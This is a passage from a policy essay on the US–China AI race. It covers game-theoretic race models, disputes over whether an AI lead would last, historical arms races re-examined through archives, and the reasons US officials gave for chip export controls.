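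A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, while at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter *µ* sets how much the result depends on skill, and the larger it is, the less a team can gain by cutting corners on safety.

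With two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, the outcome depends on what the teams know:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, cutting corners does not pay. Both teams choose total safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that capability. Weak teams gamble because they are unlikely to win otherwise, and the risk is 33 per cent.
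- If everybody knows everything, the leader can afford only as much safety as it has lead. A team that is ahead by 0.3 sets its safety at 0.3, since the runner-up would overtake it if it took more care. The risk is 42 per cent.

Moving from the second case to the third has a less regular effect than this suggests. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams under different conditions. Its values are illustrative, not forecasts.

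| Enmity *e* | Importance of skill *µ* | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the last row, sharing capabilities makes the race safer. Total ignorance is never worse than the alternatives, but governments cannot easily choose it. Armstrong and colleagues thought the AI researchers of 2013 were close to total ignorance, because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. A company that now tests its unreleased models every week knows much more about its own position. The last two columns are the relevant comparison for such a company, and either can be the safer one.

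Adding teams usually raises the risk. With the values in the top row, going from two teams to five raises the three risks to 60, 67 and 67 per cent.

Enmity is the closest thing to a motive in this model, but it combines motives that an analyst would want to separate. A government could consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster because it expects to be conquered, or because it cannot accept second place. The teams also lack information but have no false beliefs, since they know the range from which capabilities are drawn and reason correctly about it. The model therefore doesn't cover a government that is convinced of a Chinese or American lead that does not exist, as in Richardson's case of the 8 that was really a 5. In the 2016 journal version, Armstrong and colleagues make their practical advice conditional on the results holding in more realistic models.

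### RAND's model

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) object that Armstrong's model leaves out why anybody invests in the race. In their own model, two countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a lower chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both lose an amount *c*, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

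The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a coordination game, with the structure of a Stag Hunt, if *c* is larger. The left-hand side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while its rival does not. Suppose *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.2, so that this gain is 24. A country's payoffs are then:

| What the two countries do | If *c* = 10 | If *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
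| It accelerates alone | 74 | 54 |
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 26 | 6 |

Accelerating is always better when *c* = 10, but mutual restraint is stable when *c* = 30. The two columns differ only in how much harm the countries expect from haste; what they want and the size of the prize stay the same. An official who races because he thinks the danger is exaggerated may therefore look greedy to one who takes it seriously.

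In the second column, a country should hold back only if the chance that its rival will do the same exceeds 24/30, or 80 per cent. In general, the required confidence is the gain from accelerating alone divided by the cost *c*, so a cost of 240 would lower it to 10 per cent. This explains much of the difference between RAND's guarded conclusions and Katzke and Futerman's optimism. Katzke and Futerman assume dangers so extreme that a little trust is enough, whereas Abraham and colleagues leave the size of *c* open.

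Their report also covers a race that lasts many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any of them. Restraint is easier to sustain if arrival seems distant, because the ordinary returns on safer AI then have time to accumulate. Suppose both countries commit to one pace until AGI arrives, with the same figures and *c* = 10. If the chance of arrival is 10 per cent per round, the payoff from steady development has to exceed the payoff from accelerating alone by only about 1.6 per round to keep both countries at the baseline. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to exceed it by 14. A government that suspects a secret breakthrough will think the higher chance is closer to the truth, so secrecy can undo restraint even between countries that have kept their word.

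*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, starts from a more pessimistic result. In its one-shot game between the United States and China, the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Repeated rounds, "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first all make the outcome worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse and misalignment.

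### Why the models disagree about information

Abraham and colleagues want the two governments to share information and verify each other's commitments. They cite *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, among studies of how changes in rivals' information can promote cooperation. Armstrong and colleagues warn that information can raise the risk. Both conclusions can be right because the players' options for acting on what they learn differ between the models.

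In Armstrong's model, each team chooses its level of safety once, so no team can offer to slow down if the others do, or speed up later to punish a cheat. A team that learns about a rival can find out only how close the contest is, and a close contest rewards cutting corners on safety. In RAND's repeated game, a country can keep to the baseline as long as its rival does and accelerate if the rival breaks the deal. The threat to accelerate works only if the country can detect the breach.

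Two recent models of companies support the case for transparency under this second assumption. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms continuously choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of what is safe, and more likely the further ahead it goes. Pacing is harder to sustain if the firms can hide new capabilities for a fixed time before releasing them. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that the less timely the firms' information is, the further they push the technology before they stop. Even with perfect information they go further than they should, because each judges the profit from its next step as if the other will not advance.

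The kind of information also matters. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, while in RAND's, countries need to know how their rival is behaving. An inspector who could confirm that no forbidden training run was under way, without revealing how good the existing AI systems were, would meet the conditions of both models. Such inspections may be difficult because civilian and military AI overlap, as Vaynman and Volpe describe.

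Katzke and Futerman accept that this overlap rules out arms control for AI in general, but think superintelligence is different. A project to build it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and a government could keep those separate from the computers that run its military systems. They concede the argument weakens if developers learn to spread training over many sites or to train with much less computing power. Inspectors would also have to tell a forbidden project from very large commercial ones, which use the same chips and often the same methods.

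In Armstrong's model, even a government that wants only safety might also have a reason to refuse transparency, because a rival that learns how narrow the government's lead is could race harder. This is a weaker excuse for refusing to let others check an agreed limit, provided the check reveals little else.

### Simulated races

Simulation games, in which people play governments and companies and argue with each other, can include the advisers, misunderstandings and panic that equations leave out. Katzke and Futerman cite one such study, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, in which states losing the race regularly ended up in direct military conflict. According to the study, a state that has fallen behind is likely to feel justified in attacking. It may see the leader's use of "radically transformative" AI as a threat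 to its existence unless a treaty already protects other states' autonomy.

This is some evidence that fear alone could drive a state to attack, since the players could reason this way even if all they wanted from the leader was safety. It is weaker evidence about real governments, because the players put no real cities at risk and the game's designers have already decided that such AI can exist. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, which likewise begin with an acute crisis that marks a step towards transformative AI. A simulated National Security Advisor then leads a discussion of what it means. A real government would first have to find out whether the step had happened, and its officials might spend the decisive weeks disagreeing about that.

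### Is there a prize for coming first?

Every model of the race so far assumes that winning is worth more than losing. In RAND's formula, if *A* equals *B*, accelerating gains nothing and any positive danger makes restraint stable. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the follower might do better than the leader, by copying the leader's discoveries for less than the leader spent on them.

In a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, a writer who signs himself Mateusz separates several claims that advocates of racing tend to treat as one: that some possible AI would give a state a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States could build it soon enough, that American dominance would be good, and that racing remains the best policy after rivals have reacted. The second claim does not follow from the first. He points out that the United States was far stronger than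 its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to impose the governments it wanted, and that its advantage over China is much smaller.

Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that the winner of the race would gain an AI able to overpower a nuclear-armed state. Such an AI would have to improve too fast for rivals to keep up, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. They derive three dangers from these assumptions.

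The first danger is war. If the advantage is real, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this if China failed to understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to keep the project secret, but buildings that large are difficult to hide. China might also hold back if it believed it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be close, with no time to spare for safety. If spies could steal the models, the American lead would disappear, but preventing theft would make an attack more tempting.

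The second is loss of control. The rapid improvement that would produce a decisive advantage would also leave the least time to work out how to control the system, and a system that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's army. The third is that whoever ran the project would have the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign states. This is a serious problem for anyone who justifies the race as a defence of democracy. An official who has no answer to it may still be sincere, since people often don't work out everything their own premises imply.

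Under this argument, a rational state could still choose to build superintelligence, and Katzke and Futerman give an example. American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they do not. They consider the two outcomes equally bad, so they build it. A government that wanted only to survive would thus accept a one-in-ten chance of destroying everyone, itself included. It would stop if an agreement could bring the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 per cent. The argument does not apply to a government that puts the risk of losing control near zero or does not take superintelligence seriously.

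In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) dispute that there is a prize to win. The space race ended when somebody reached the Moon, but they see no equivalent for AI, only a continuing competition in which leads are brief because knowledge leaks so easily. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, without explaining how it worked. The release proved that the approach could succeed, and four months later China's DeepSeek had a reasoning model of its own. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models, to train their own on the answers. If such leaks are typical, a leader that speeds up also speeds up its followers.

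Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads have lasted for decades in some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. They argue that those leads rest on factories and on skills that nobody can write down, while AI spreads through papers, products and people who change jobs. The distinction is less clear than they suggest, because frontier AI needs those chips. Their best examples also concern models that companies had published or sold. A model that a laboratory kept to itself would not leak through customer accounts, and rivals could not learn from its release that a method worked, so they would have to steal it. Arbel and Tokson think theft would be fairly easy, given the state of security at American companies, but the record of public releases cannot establish that forecast.

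The strongest argument that a lead in AI would last is that AI may begin to improve itself. Arbel and Tokson answer that a lasting lead would require exponential growth, which shortages of hardware and electricity will probably prevent. Whether a lead would last depends on how fast capability grows, which nobody knows. Suppose two countries follow the same path six months apart. If capability doubles every six months, the leader stays twice as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader stays 64 times as capable. If capability grows by equal steps instead, the leader is a third ahead after two years and about 5 per cent ahead after ten. Rendall and colleagues think the use of AI to write AI software may already show the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle, but this evidence is compatible with any of these growth patterns.

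Another argument for racing does not depend on there being a finish line. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays did much to popularise the race, argued that the United States could use a healthy lead to slow down at the dangerous moment and make its systems safe, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Armstrong's model gives this some support, since the leader's safety rises with its lead when all capabilities are known. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan assumes China would neither attack first nor resist in ways that caused unacceptable harm, and that Washington would choose to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration gives safety that priority.

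The argument from fear is a more direct reply to Arbel and Tokson. They concede that a state could gain a lasting victory by using a temporary lead to conquer its rival, disable it or threaten it into permanent submission, and they call this a moral abomination that Americans ought to debate openly. But a frightened government is concerned with whether its rival would do this, not whether it would do so itself. If it cannot rule that out, a lead of a few months could matter enormously, even if knowledge leaked as fast as Arbel and Tokson expect.

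Governments can also race for a decisive advantage that no AI can deliver in time. If two governments both think an AI might deliver one, Mateusz expects that they could end up in something like the Cold War standoff, with more dangerous weapons on each side and neither able to use them safely. Arbel and Tokson think that talk of a race could itself create the security dilemma, and each round of investment would then look like proof that the race was real.

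## Past rivalries whose motives were later checked in the archives

Governments in a race have to guess at each other's plans. If both countries later open their files, historians can compare what one government said about its rival with what its officials privately believed and what the rival was actually doing, a check that neither theory nor formal models allow.

Governments release their files late and in part, and sometimes only because they have lost a war. Even the secret papers may not reveal the underlying motive, because officials also used them to argue for what they wanted. A navy office asking for money, for example, has a reason to exaggerate a threat.

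### Britain and the German fleet

In 1898 and 1900 Germany passed laws to build a large battle fleet. Its statesmen denied having any designs on the British Empire. On 1 January 1907 Eyre Crowe, an official at the British Foreign Office, sent the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, a long paper on whether to believe them.

Crowe's (1907) *Memorandum on the present state of British Relations with France and Germany* set out two theories that would fit the facts. One was that Germany was deliberately seeking political dominance and mastery of the sea, which would eventually threaten Britain's existence. The other was that Germany had no such plan and was only promoting its trade and culture wherever it saw an opening, under leaders who did not really know where they were going.

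Crowe based his case for a deliberate plan on Prussia's history of expansion by conquest, the Kaiser's sayings ("The trident must be in our hand"), and twenty years of colonial quarrels in which, by his account, Britain had made repeated concessions and got no friendship in return. But he saw that a Germany with such a plan should have kept Britain friendly until the fleet was ready, and it had antagonized Britain instead. He also saw that the fleet could not settle the matter, because Germany would be wise to build a powerful navy whether or not it had such a plan. This problem is called observational equivalence, and Crowe recognized it seventy years before Jervis's article.

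Crowe concluded that Britain did not have to decide whether Germany's expansion was planned. An unplanned expansion could become a planned one at any time, and German dominance would be just as dangerous if it came about without a plan. He thought Britain should leave Germany's peaceful expansion alone, refuse one-sided bargains, and convince Germany that it would build two ships for every German one. He advised against telling Germany how large a fleet it could have, since that would probably make it build more.

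A recently retired head of the Foreign Office, who had handled many of the same disputes and knew much the same record, disagreed with him about Germany's character and motives. He thought its diplomats grasping and often disagreeable, but he remembered occasions when they had been helpful, and he noted that Germany lived between two powerful and discontented neighbours. He added that a foreigner who read the British newspapers might picture the British Empire as a gouty giant that screamed whenever anybody came near.

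Neither of Crowe's theories explains Germany's shipbuilding by fear of Britain. He accepted that a country supreme at sea would naturally inspire "universal jealousy and fear", but he did not count this among Germany's reasons. German naval officials did, in an internal Imperial Naval Office draft of February 1900 about securing Germany against an English attack. *The “Risk Fleet”* argues that Germany could not strike at British trade because it lacked overseas bases, but that Britain had no army to protect it if its home fleet was beaten. A German fleet able to take on the home fleet would therefore keep Germany safe. The new law would raise the German battle fleet from one-third to two-thirds of the strength of Britain's. The officials were confident that Britain could not expand at the same rate, because it had so many old ships to replace and such trouble finding crews, but Britain outbuilt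 Germany.

The draft promises both peace and "substantial naval power against England", so it can be read as a product of fear or of ambition. Defence-in-Depth's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage?* (2016) similarly reports that secret German papers make the intention to challenge British sea power clear, but that historians dispute the motive. New documents have kept changing historians' accounts. When Volker Berghahn published his study of navy chief Alfred von Tirpitz's plan, the historian Jonathan Steinberg wrote that passages of his own recent article were "undoubtedly wrong", because he had not known of plans from 1903 and 1904 for a gigantic expansion.

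The German documents also show a domestic aim. Tirpitz wanted to free the navy's budget from the control of the Reichstag, the elected parliament, and so protect the monarchy's constitution. The same archive can therefore support explanations based on fear, ambition or regime survival. In *England and the German Fleet*, Tirpitz (1920) blamed British hostility and German diplomacy, but he was writing after the defeat and had a reputation to defend.

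Crowe was right that Germany meant to challenge Britain at sea, and he had good reason to distrust its assurances. In 1904 the German chancellor told the Reichstag that Germany had no objection to Britain's new agreement with France, and a year later Germany was threatening France with war over Morocco. Crowe's advice to respond the same way whatever Germany's motives is harder to assess, because no discovery about those motives could have counted against it. A German official could also have made the same argument about Britain, whose fleet would have been dangerous to Germany whatever the British intended.

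### The German bomb

Allied scientists pressed for an atomic bomb because they thought Germany might get one first. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* calls this the key motivation for most advocates of the American project, including Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard. For a time, American officials believed the Germans were well ahead, according to Houghton, a historian of nuclear intelligence.

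For three years, the United States raced Germany to build an atomic bomb after Germany had dropped out. In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a crash programme, after the armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists had estimated that a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war. German scientists continued their research but, as the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Race for the Bomb* notes, never turned it into a large industrial effort like the American one.

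There is little evidence on whether Germany knew it had a competitor. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, found hardly anything published on the question. He warns that the absence of a German bomb does not prove that Germany was unaware of the American project, since officials may have received reports of it and disbelieved them, or failed to pass them on.

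An intelligence mission called Alsos accompanied the Allied armies as they advanced through Europe, to seize German laboratories, papers and physicists. At Strasbourg in November 1944, it found documents that its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, later called "irrefutable" proof that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* records that the first American test was still eight months away.

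The American project continued after the danger of a German bomb had disappeared. This is about as close as historians can get to rerunning a decision with one consideration removed. Fear of a German bomb can't have kept the project going in 1945. It may still have been the reason the project started in 1942, since a policy can continue for new reasons after the original one is gone.

The United States had other possible motives for building the bomb. In September 1944, two months before Strasbourg, Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in a secret memorandum that they might use it against Japan. The Soviet Union was also becoming a rival. Shortly after the fighting in Europe ended, the Alsos team moved overnight into a German town that Soviet troops were about to occupy and removed a large stock of radium without telling the Soviets. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of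 1944 because the German danger had passed, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed. He later recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had said over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. That is one man's memory, published some forty years later, and even if accurate, it gives Groves's view and not necessarily Roosevelt's.

The natural experiment is imperfect. According to the historian's blog Restricted Data, certainty about the German programme came only in the spring of 1945, and the point at which the fear began to fade is much harder to date. By that spring the factories had been built and most of the money spent, so finishing the bomb cost far less than building it from scratch. Few governments would have stopped at that point, whatever their reasons for starting.

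The Bulletin argues that the scientists were right to push ahead in 1942 given how little they knew, but that better intelligence could have reduced the need for the project and delayed the arrival of nuclear weapons. It draws a general lesson about false alarms, but the next case involved the opposite error. Houghton examines how American intelligence judged the German programme correctly by the end of 1944 but then failed to foresee the Soviet bomb of 1949, which came almost four years earlier than American experts had expected. One difference is that American investigators could enter laboratories in Germany, through the Alsos mission, but not in the Soviet Union.

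### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it put the first satellite into orbit. That December, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet missile programme had "an extremely high priority" and might already be a crash effort. Politicians, including John F. Kennedy, soon argued that the United States had to close a "missile gap".

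The agencies tried to forecast how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have on launchers in the middle of 1961. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) list what each had thought the year before, and official estimates before and after allow a comparison:

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers, mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| Early 1960, joint estimate | 140–200 |
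| 1960, Air Force | 200 |
| 1960, CIA | 150 |
| 1960, Army and Navy | 50 |
| June 1961, joint estimate | 50–100 |
| September 1961, joint estimate | 10–25 |

Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who advised on nuclear planning, wrote in his memoir that the September 1961 estimate had found "exactly four" Soviet ICBMs, against about forty American ones. The Bulletin repeats his figure. Four may well be close to the true number, but the estimate itself gave a range. On either figure, the United States had more ICBMs than the Soviet Union.

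The early forecasts were so wrong because hardly anybody had seen the missiles. Analysts knew that the Soviet Union could build a large force and assumed that it would. In April 1960 a small group drawn from several agencies reported that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational ICBM site in the country. This contradicted the official estimate, which projected 35 missiles on launchers by that summer, so the agencies set up a permanent group to search for more sites. According to its contents list, the June 1961 estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), considered test firings, signs of production, suspected sites and Soviet statements. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had been claiming that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

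The Air Force, which would operate most of America's new missiles, gave the highest figure, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Budgets may have influenced all three, but the services could also have disagreed honestly, because the evidence was thin enough to support very different guesses.

Estimates of the number of Soviet launchers fell within weeks once better evidence arrived. On 6 September 1961 an intelligence official wrote, in a document since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, that 50 to 100 launchers was "probably too high" and that opinions ran from "a few" to 125. The revised estimate, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), followed on 21 September and drew on the first positive identification of Soviet sites for long-range missiles. A later CIA essay credits spies, intercepted communications and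 photographs together with closing what had really been an information gap.

The American build-up did not shrink at this point, as one would expect if fear of a Soviet lead had been the motive. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, their defence secretary, said in 1967 that he had had no evidence in 1961 of a Soviet plan for a large force, but that the Soviet Union had the capacity to build one and he felt obliged to insure against it. This is close to Crowe's argument, since it rests on a rival's capacity rather than on evidence of its intentions. However, McNamara gave this justification six years later, and it doesn't rule out pressure from the Air Force or the attraction of superiority.

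Events after 1961 can support either side. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (March 1963) reported that American agencies saw no sign of the Soviet Union trying to match the United States in intercontinental weapons. By October 1972 the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,527 ICBM launchers, compared with 1,054 American ones, which makes McNamara's insurance look prudent. But Soviet leaders may have decided on parity because they saw the American build-up, in which case the insurance helped to cause the Soviet build-up it was meant to guard against. Nobody could have predicted which of these would happen from an accurate count of launchers in 1961.

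### The war scare of 1983 and the Soviet interviews

In the early 1980s Soviet officials said that the United States was making nuclear war more likely. American analysts had to decide whether the officials believed this. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its commanders rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The next month the CIA judged that Moscow was "playing up the 'war danger'" and did not expect a military confrontation soon. The agency reviewed the matter in 1984 and again played down the danger.

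Leonard Perroots had been in charge of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe during the exercise. In January 1989, shortly before he retired, he sent senior officials a letter complaining that they had not taken the Soviet scare seriously enough. His letter led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, to investigate, as the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare “Potentially Disastrous”* recounts. The board concluded in February 1990 that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger" in 1983. According to a summary by someone who helped write the report, published by the National Security Archive, Soviet leaders had genuinely believed that the Americans were planning a nuclear first strike.

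This was a serious correction of the earlier view, but the board did not have the Soviet side of the record. It read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews, all with American and British officials. It could show that the CIA had dismissed the signs of alarm too quickly, but it had less evidence of what Soviet leaders privately thought. The National Security Archive (2015), which spent twelve years getting the report released, says the report shows that the scare was real, but acknowledges that historians disagree vehemently. The Journal, an Irish news site, lists disputed questions, such as whether the leaders' rhetoric was meant for a domestic audience and whether their military measures were preparation for war or a message. Frightened leaders could have intended the measures as both preparation and a message.

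The Soviet complaints were weak evidence of fear because, as Fearon explains, a scheming government would have made them too. But they were not evidence against fear either, though the CIA's analysts seem to have treated them that way.

After the Cold War, researchers could ask Soviet officials about their motives directly. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study the Pentagon commissioned from the contractor BDM, drew on interviews with former Soviet commanders and planners, including Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, and with Americans such as Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary. Its main finding, according to History News Network, was that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and understated Moscow's fear of an American first strike. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), a doctoral thesis on the same subject,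 compared the Soviet testimony with American intelligence estimates from the period.

The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) includes an account of a 1972 command exercise from a Soviet general who was there. Leaders in the Kremlin heard a briefing on a hypothetical American attack that killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85 per cent of the country's industrial capacity. When the time came for Leonid Brezhnev to push a button, he "trembled" and asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise.

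Interviews like these are better evidence than public statements, because the speakers no longer had a negotiating position to protect. But they still had reputations, and an officer of a defeated superpower may prefer to remember it as frightened rather than aggressive. Brezhnev's trembling shows that he dreaded nuclear war, but it does not show that his foreign policy was defensive, since a leader who is terrified of an American strike can still want more influence in Africa or Afghanistan.

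### What leaders and their analysts look at

The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2014), in *Knowing the adversary*, used archives to study how governments judge an adversary's intentions. Her three cases are British assessments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, American assessments of the Soviet Union under Carter, and American assessments under Reagan at the end of the Cold War. She asked which indicators, such as the adversary's military forces or costly actions, people cited when their view of the adversary changed or stayed the same.

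Leaders and intelligence services paid attention to different information. Leaders relied on what Yarhi-Milo calls "vivid" information, above all their own impressions from meetings, which they interpreted through their existing beliefs. She told Princeton Alumni Weekly that they often set aside their experts' evaluations. Intelligence services concentrated on the adversary's military capabilities, which they had the staff and methods to measure. A president and his analysts could disagree about a rival even when they had the same facts, because each gave weight to facts the other ignored.

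This complicates the theory of costly signals. A state may make a major concession, believing its meaning is obvious, and find that the other side's president was focused on personal meetings while his analysts were focused on the size of its military forces. Costly signals can still work, but only if someone in power notices them.

Her study is less informative about whether leaders' personal impressions or analysts' assessments are the better guide. Neville Chamberlain met Adolf Hitler in 1938 and came away thinking he could rely on Hitler's word. Ronald Reagan met Gorbachev and came away thinking that he was a different kind of Soviet leader. Personal impressions misled Chamberlain but served Reagan well, so always trusting them would have failed once, as would always trusting the analysts.

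The study has other weaknesses as evidence about rivals in general. Its observers were all British or American, and leaders in Beijing, who work with a different kind of bureaucracy, may judge intentions differently. It also relies on the reasons people gave at the time. A president who had already decided to negotiate might cite a good meeting to persuade his cabinet, and the minutes would then record a justification instead of the cause of his belief. Reading many private papers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Leaders' existing beliefs also affect which information they find vivid, so the theory could to some extent explain whatever they happened to notice.

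### How the indicators performed, and where AI differs

Seeing a rival's equipment and papers directly has been the most reliable way to judge its capabilities. The evidence from Strasbourg and from the missile sites in 1961 ended arguments that had gone on for years. Analysts did badly when they inferred what a rival would build from what it could build, and they erred in both directions. They overestimated the number of Soviet missiles in 1960, and in the 1940s they expected the Soviet bomb later than it came. Past false alarms are therefore a poor reason to assume that the next alarm is false, but a better reason to ask whether anyone has seen the feared capability.

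The most informative evidence of governments' motives was what they did when a danger turned out to be smaller than they had thought. The American bomb and missile programmes both continued after they lost their original justification. Public statements were unreliable, both reassuring ones like the German chancellor's in 1904 and boastful ones like Khrushchev's, but the alarm of 1983 shows that ignoring them could also be a mistake. Secret papers are better evidence, but more than a century later historians still argue over what the German naval files show about fear and ambition.

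Claims about AI are harder to check than claims about ships and missiles were. A battleship spent years in a yard, an early ICBM needed a large fixed site, and a photograph of either gave a fair idea of what it could do. From a photograph of a data centre and its power supply, an analyst may be able to estimate the number of chips, but not how good the models inside are. Khrushchev's boast that the Soviet Union was turning out missiles like sausages would have been harder to disprove if it had been about software. The Bulletin cites the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who argues that progress in AI is relatively easy to fake and that rivals may then spend heavily to copy an ability that nobody has.

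A rival's AI is easier to assess than Soviet missiles were in one respect, because anyone can test a model once a company has released it, whereas American analysts could not buy a Soviet missile to test. The remaining uncertainty is about what laboratories have not released, and the fear of a sudden breakthrough is also about those unreleased systems.

The archives on the AI competition will probably not open in time to help. In March 1917, ten years after Crowe wrote his memorandum and with Britain at war with Germany, a minister told Parliament that it was "extremely able" but was reluctant to publish it (Hansard, 1917). The board's report on the 1983 scare stayed secret for twenty-five years. Much of the record on American AI also belongs to private companies, which have no general duty to give their papers to a national archive. Future historians may therefore learn what officials in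 Washington feared in 2026 without learning what the laboratories had told them.

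## What American officials say

Because the archives are still closed, any study of why the United States is racing has to begin with speeches, reports and the preambles of regulations. In these, American officials give four kinds of reason. They warn that a rival will catch up, spring a surprise or use AI against the country (fear), treat being ahead as an aim in itself (dominance), promise growth or exports (prosperity), and argue that AI will spread the politics of whoever builds it (values). Officials used all four between 2021 and 2026, but the emphasis shifted, and so did their idea of what winning meant.

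### From a comfortable lead to the largest possible one

Congress set up the 15-member National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through a defence law and asked it to address the country's "national security and defense needs", so security was its subject before the members had met. In its 2021 *Final Report*, the commission called its recommendations "a strategy for winning the AI era".

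Its chair, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and its vice chair, Robert Work, nevertheless used all four reasons in their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*. They feared that AI tools would be "weapons of first resort" and took seriously China's ambition to lead the world in AI within a decade. They wanted to win for the sake of "prosperity, security, and welfare", and they also called the contest "a values competition", citing China's use of AI for surveillance. They asked Congress for $40 billion for AI research and perhaps $35 billion for chip factories. To get that much money, they had to win over people who care about different things, so it is hard to tell which reasons motivated them.

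Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, emphasized values when he spoke at the commission's summit that July. He warned of surveillance systems that "monitor, punish, and condition behavior at scale", of automated disinformation, and of competitors who would use their hold on supply chains to coerce others (Sullivan 2021, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

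The clearest change of policy came on 16 September 2022, when National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan told technology-policy specialists that the United States had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). The country had previously followed a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies.

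Suppose American companies make generation 10 of a chip and may sell generation 8 to China. Under the old policy, a sliding scale, they could sell generation 10 once they reached generation 12, so the gap would stay at two generations. Under the new policy, the limit could stay at generation 8, and the gap would grow to four. Unlike the old policy, the new one did not specify how large a lead was enough. Theorists would expect such an open-ended aim from a greedy state, though offensive realists would also expect it from a frightened one.

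Sullivan gave fear as the reason, describing a competitor "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership" and willing to spend almost without limit. But he also said that sanctions had forced Russia to use dishwasher chips in its military equipment, and concluded that export controls could be a "new strategic asset" to use against adversaries, which is a more aggressive purpose than protecting a lead.

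### The stated grounds of the chip rules

Three weeks later, on 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The stated grounds were narrower than Sullivan's. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), China was using such chips to produce advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions, and commit human rights abuses. In the rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) cited China's strategy of military-civil fusion. Thea Rozman Kendler, an assistant secretary, said in the press release that American technological leadership was "about values as well as innovation". Nobody quoted there repeated Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead.

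The department had good reason to leave it out, whatever its officials thought. It acted under a law that allows export controls for national security and foreign policy reasons, and its lawyers would have wanted the rule justified on those grounds. It had also consulted allied governments, which would probably find it easier to support a measure to limit Chinese weapons than one to secure American primacy.

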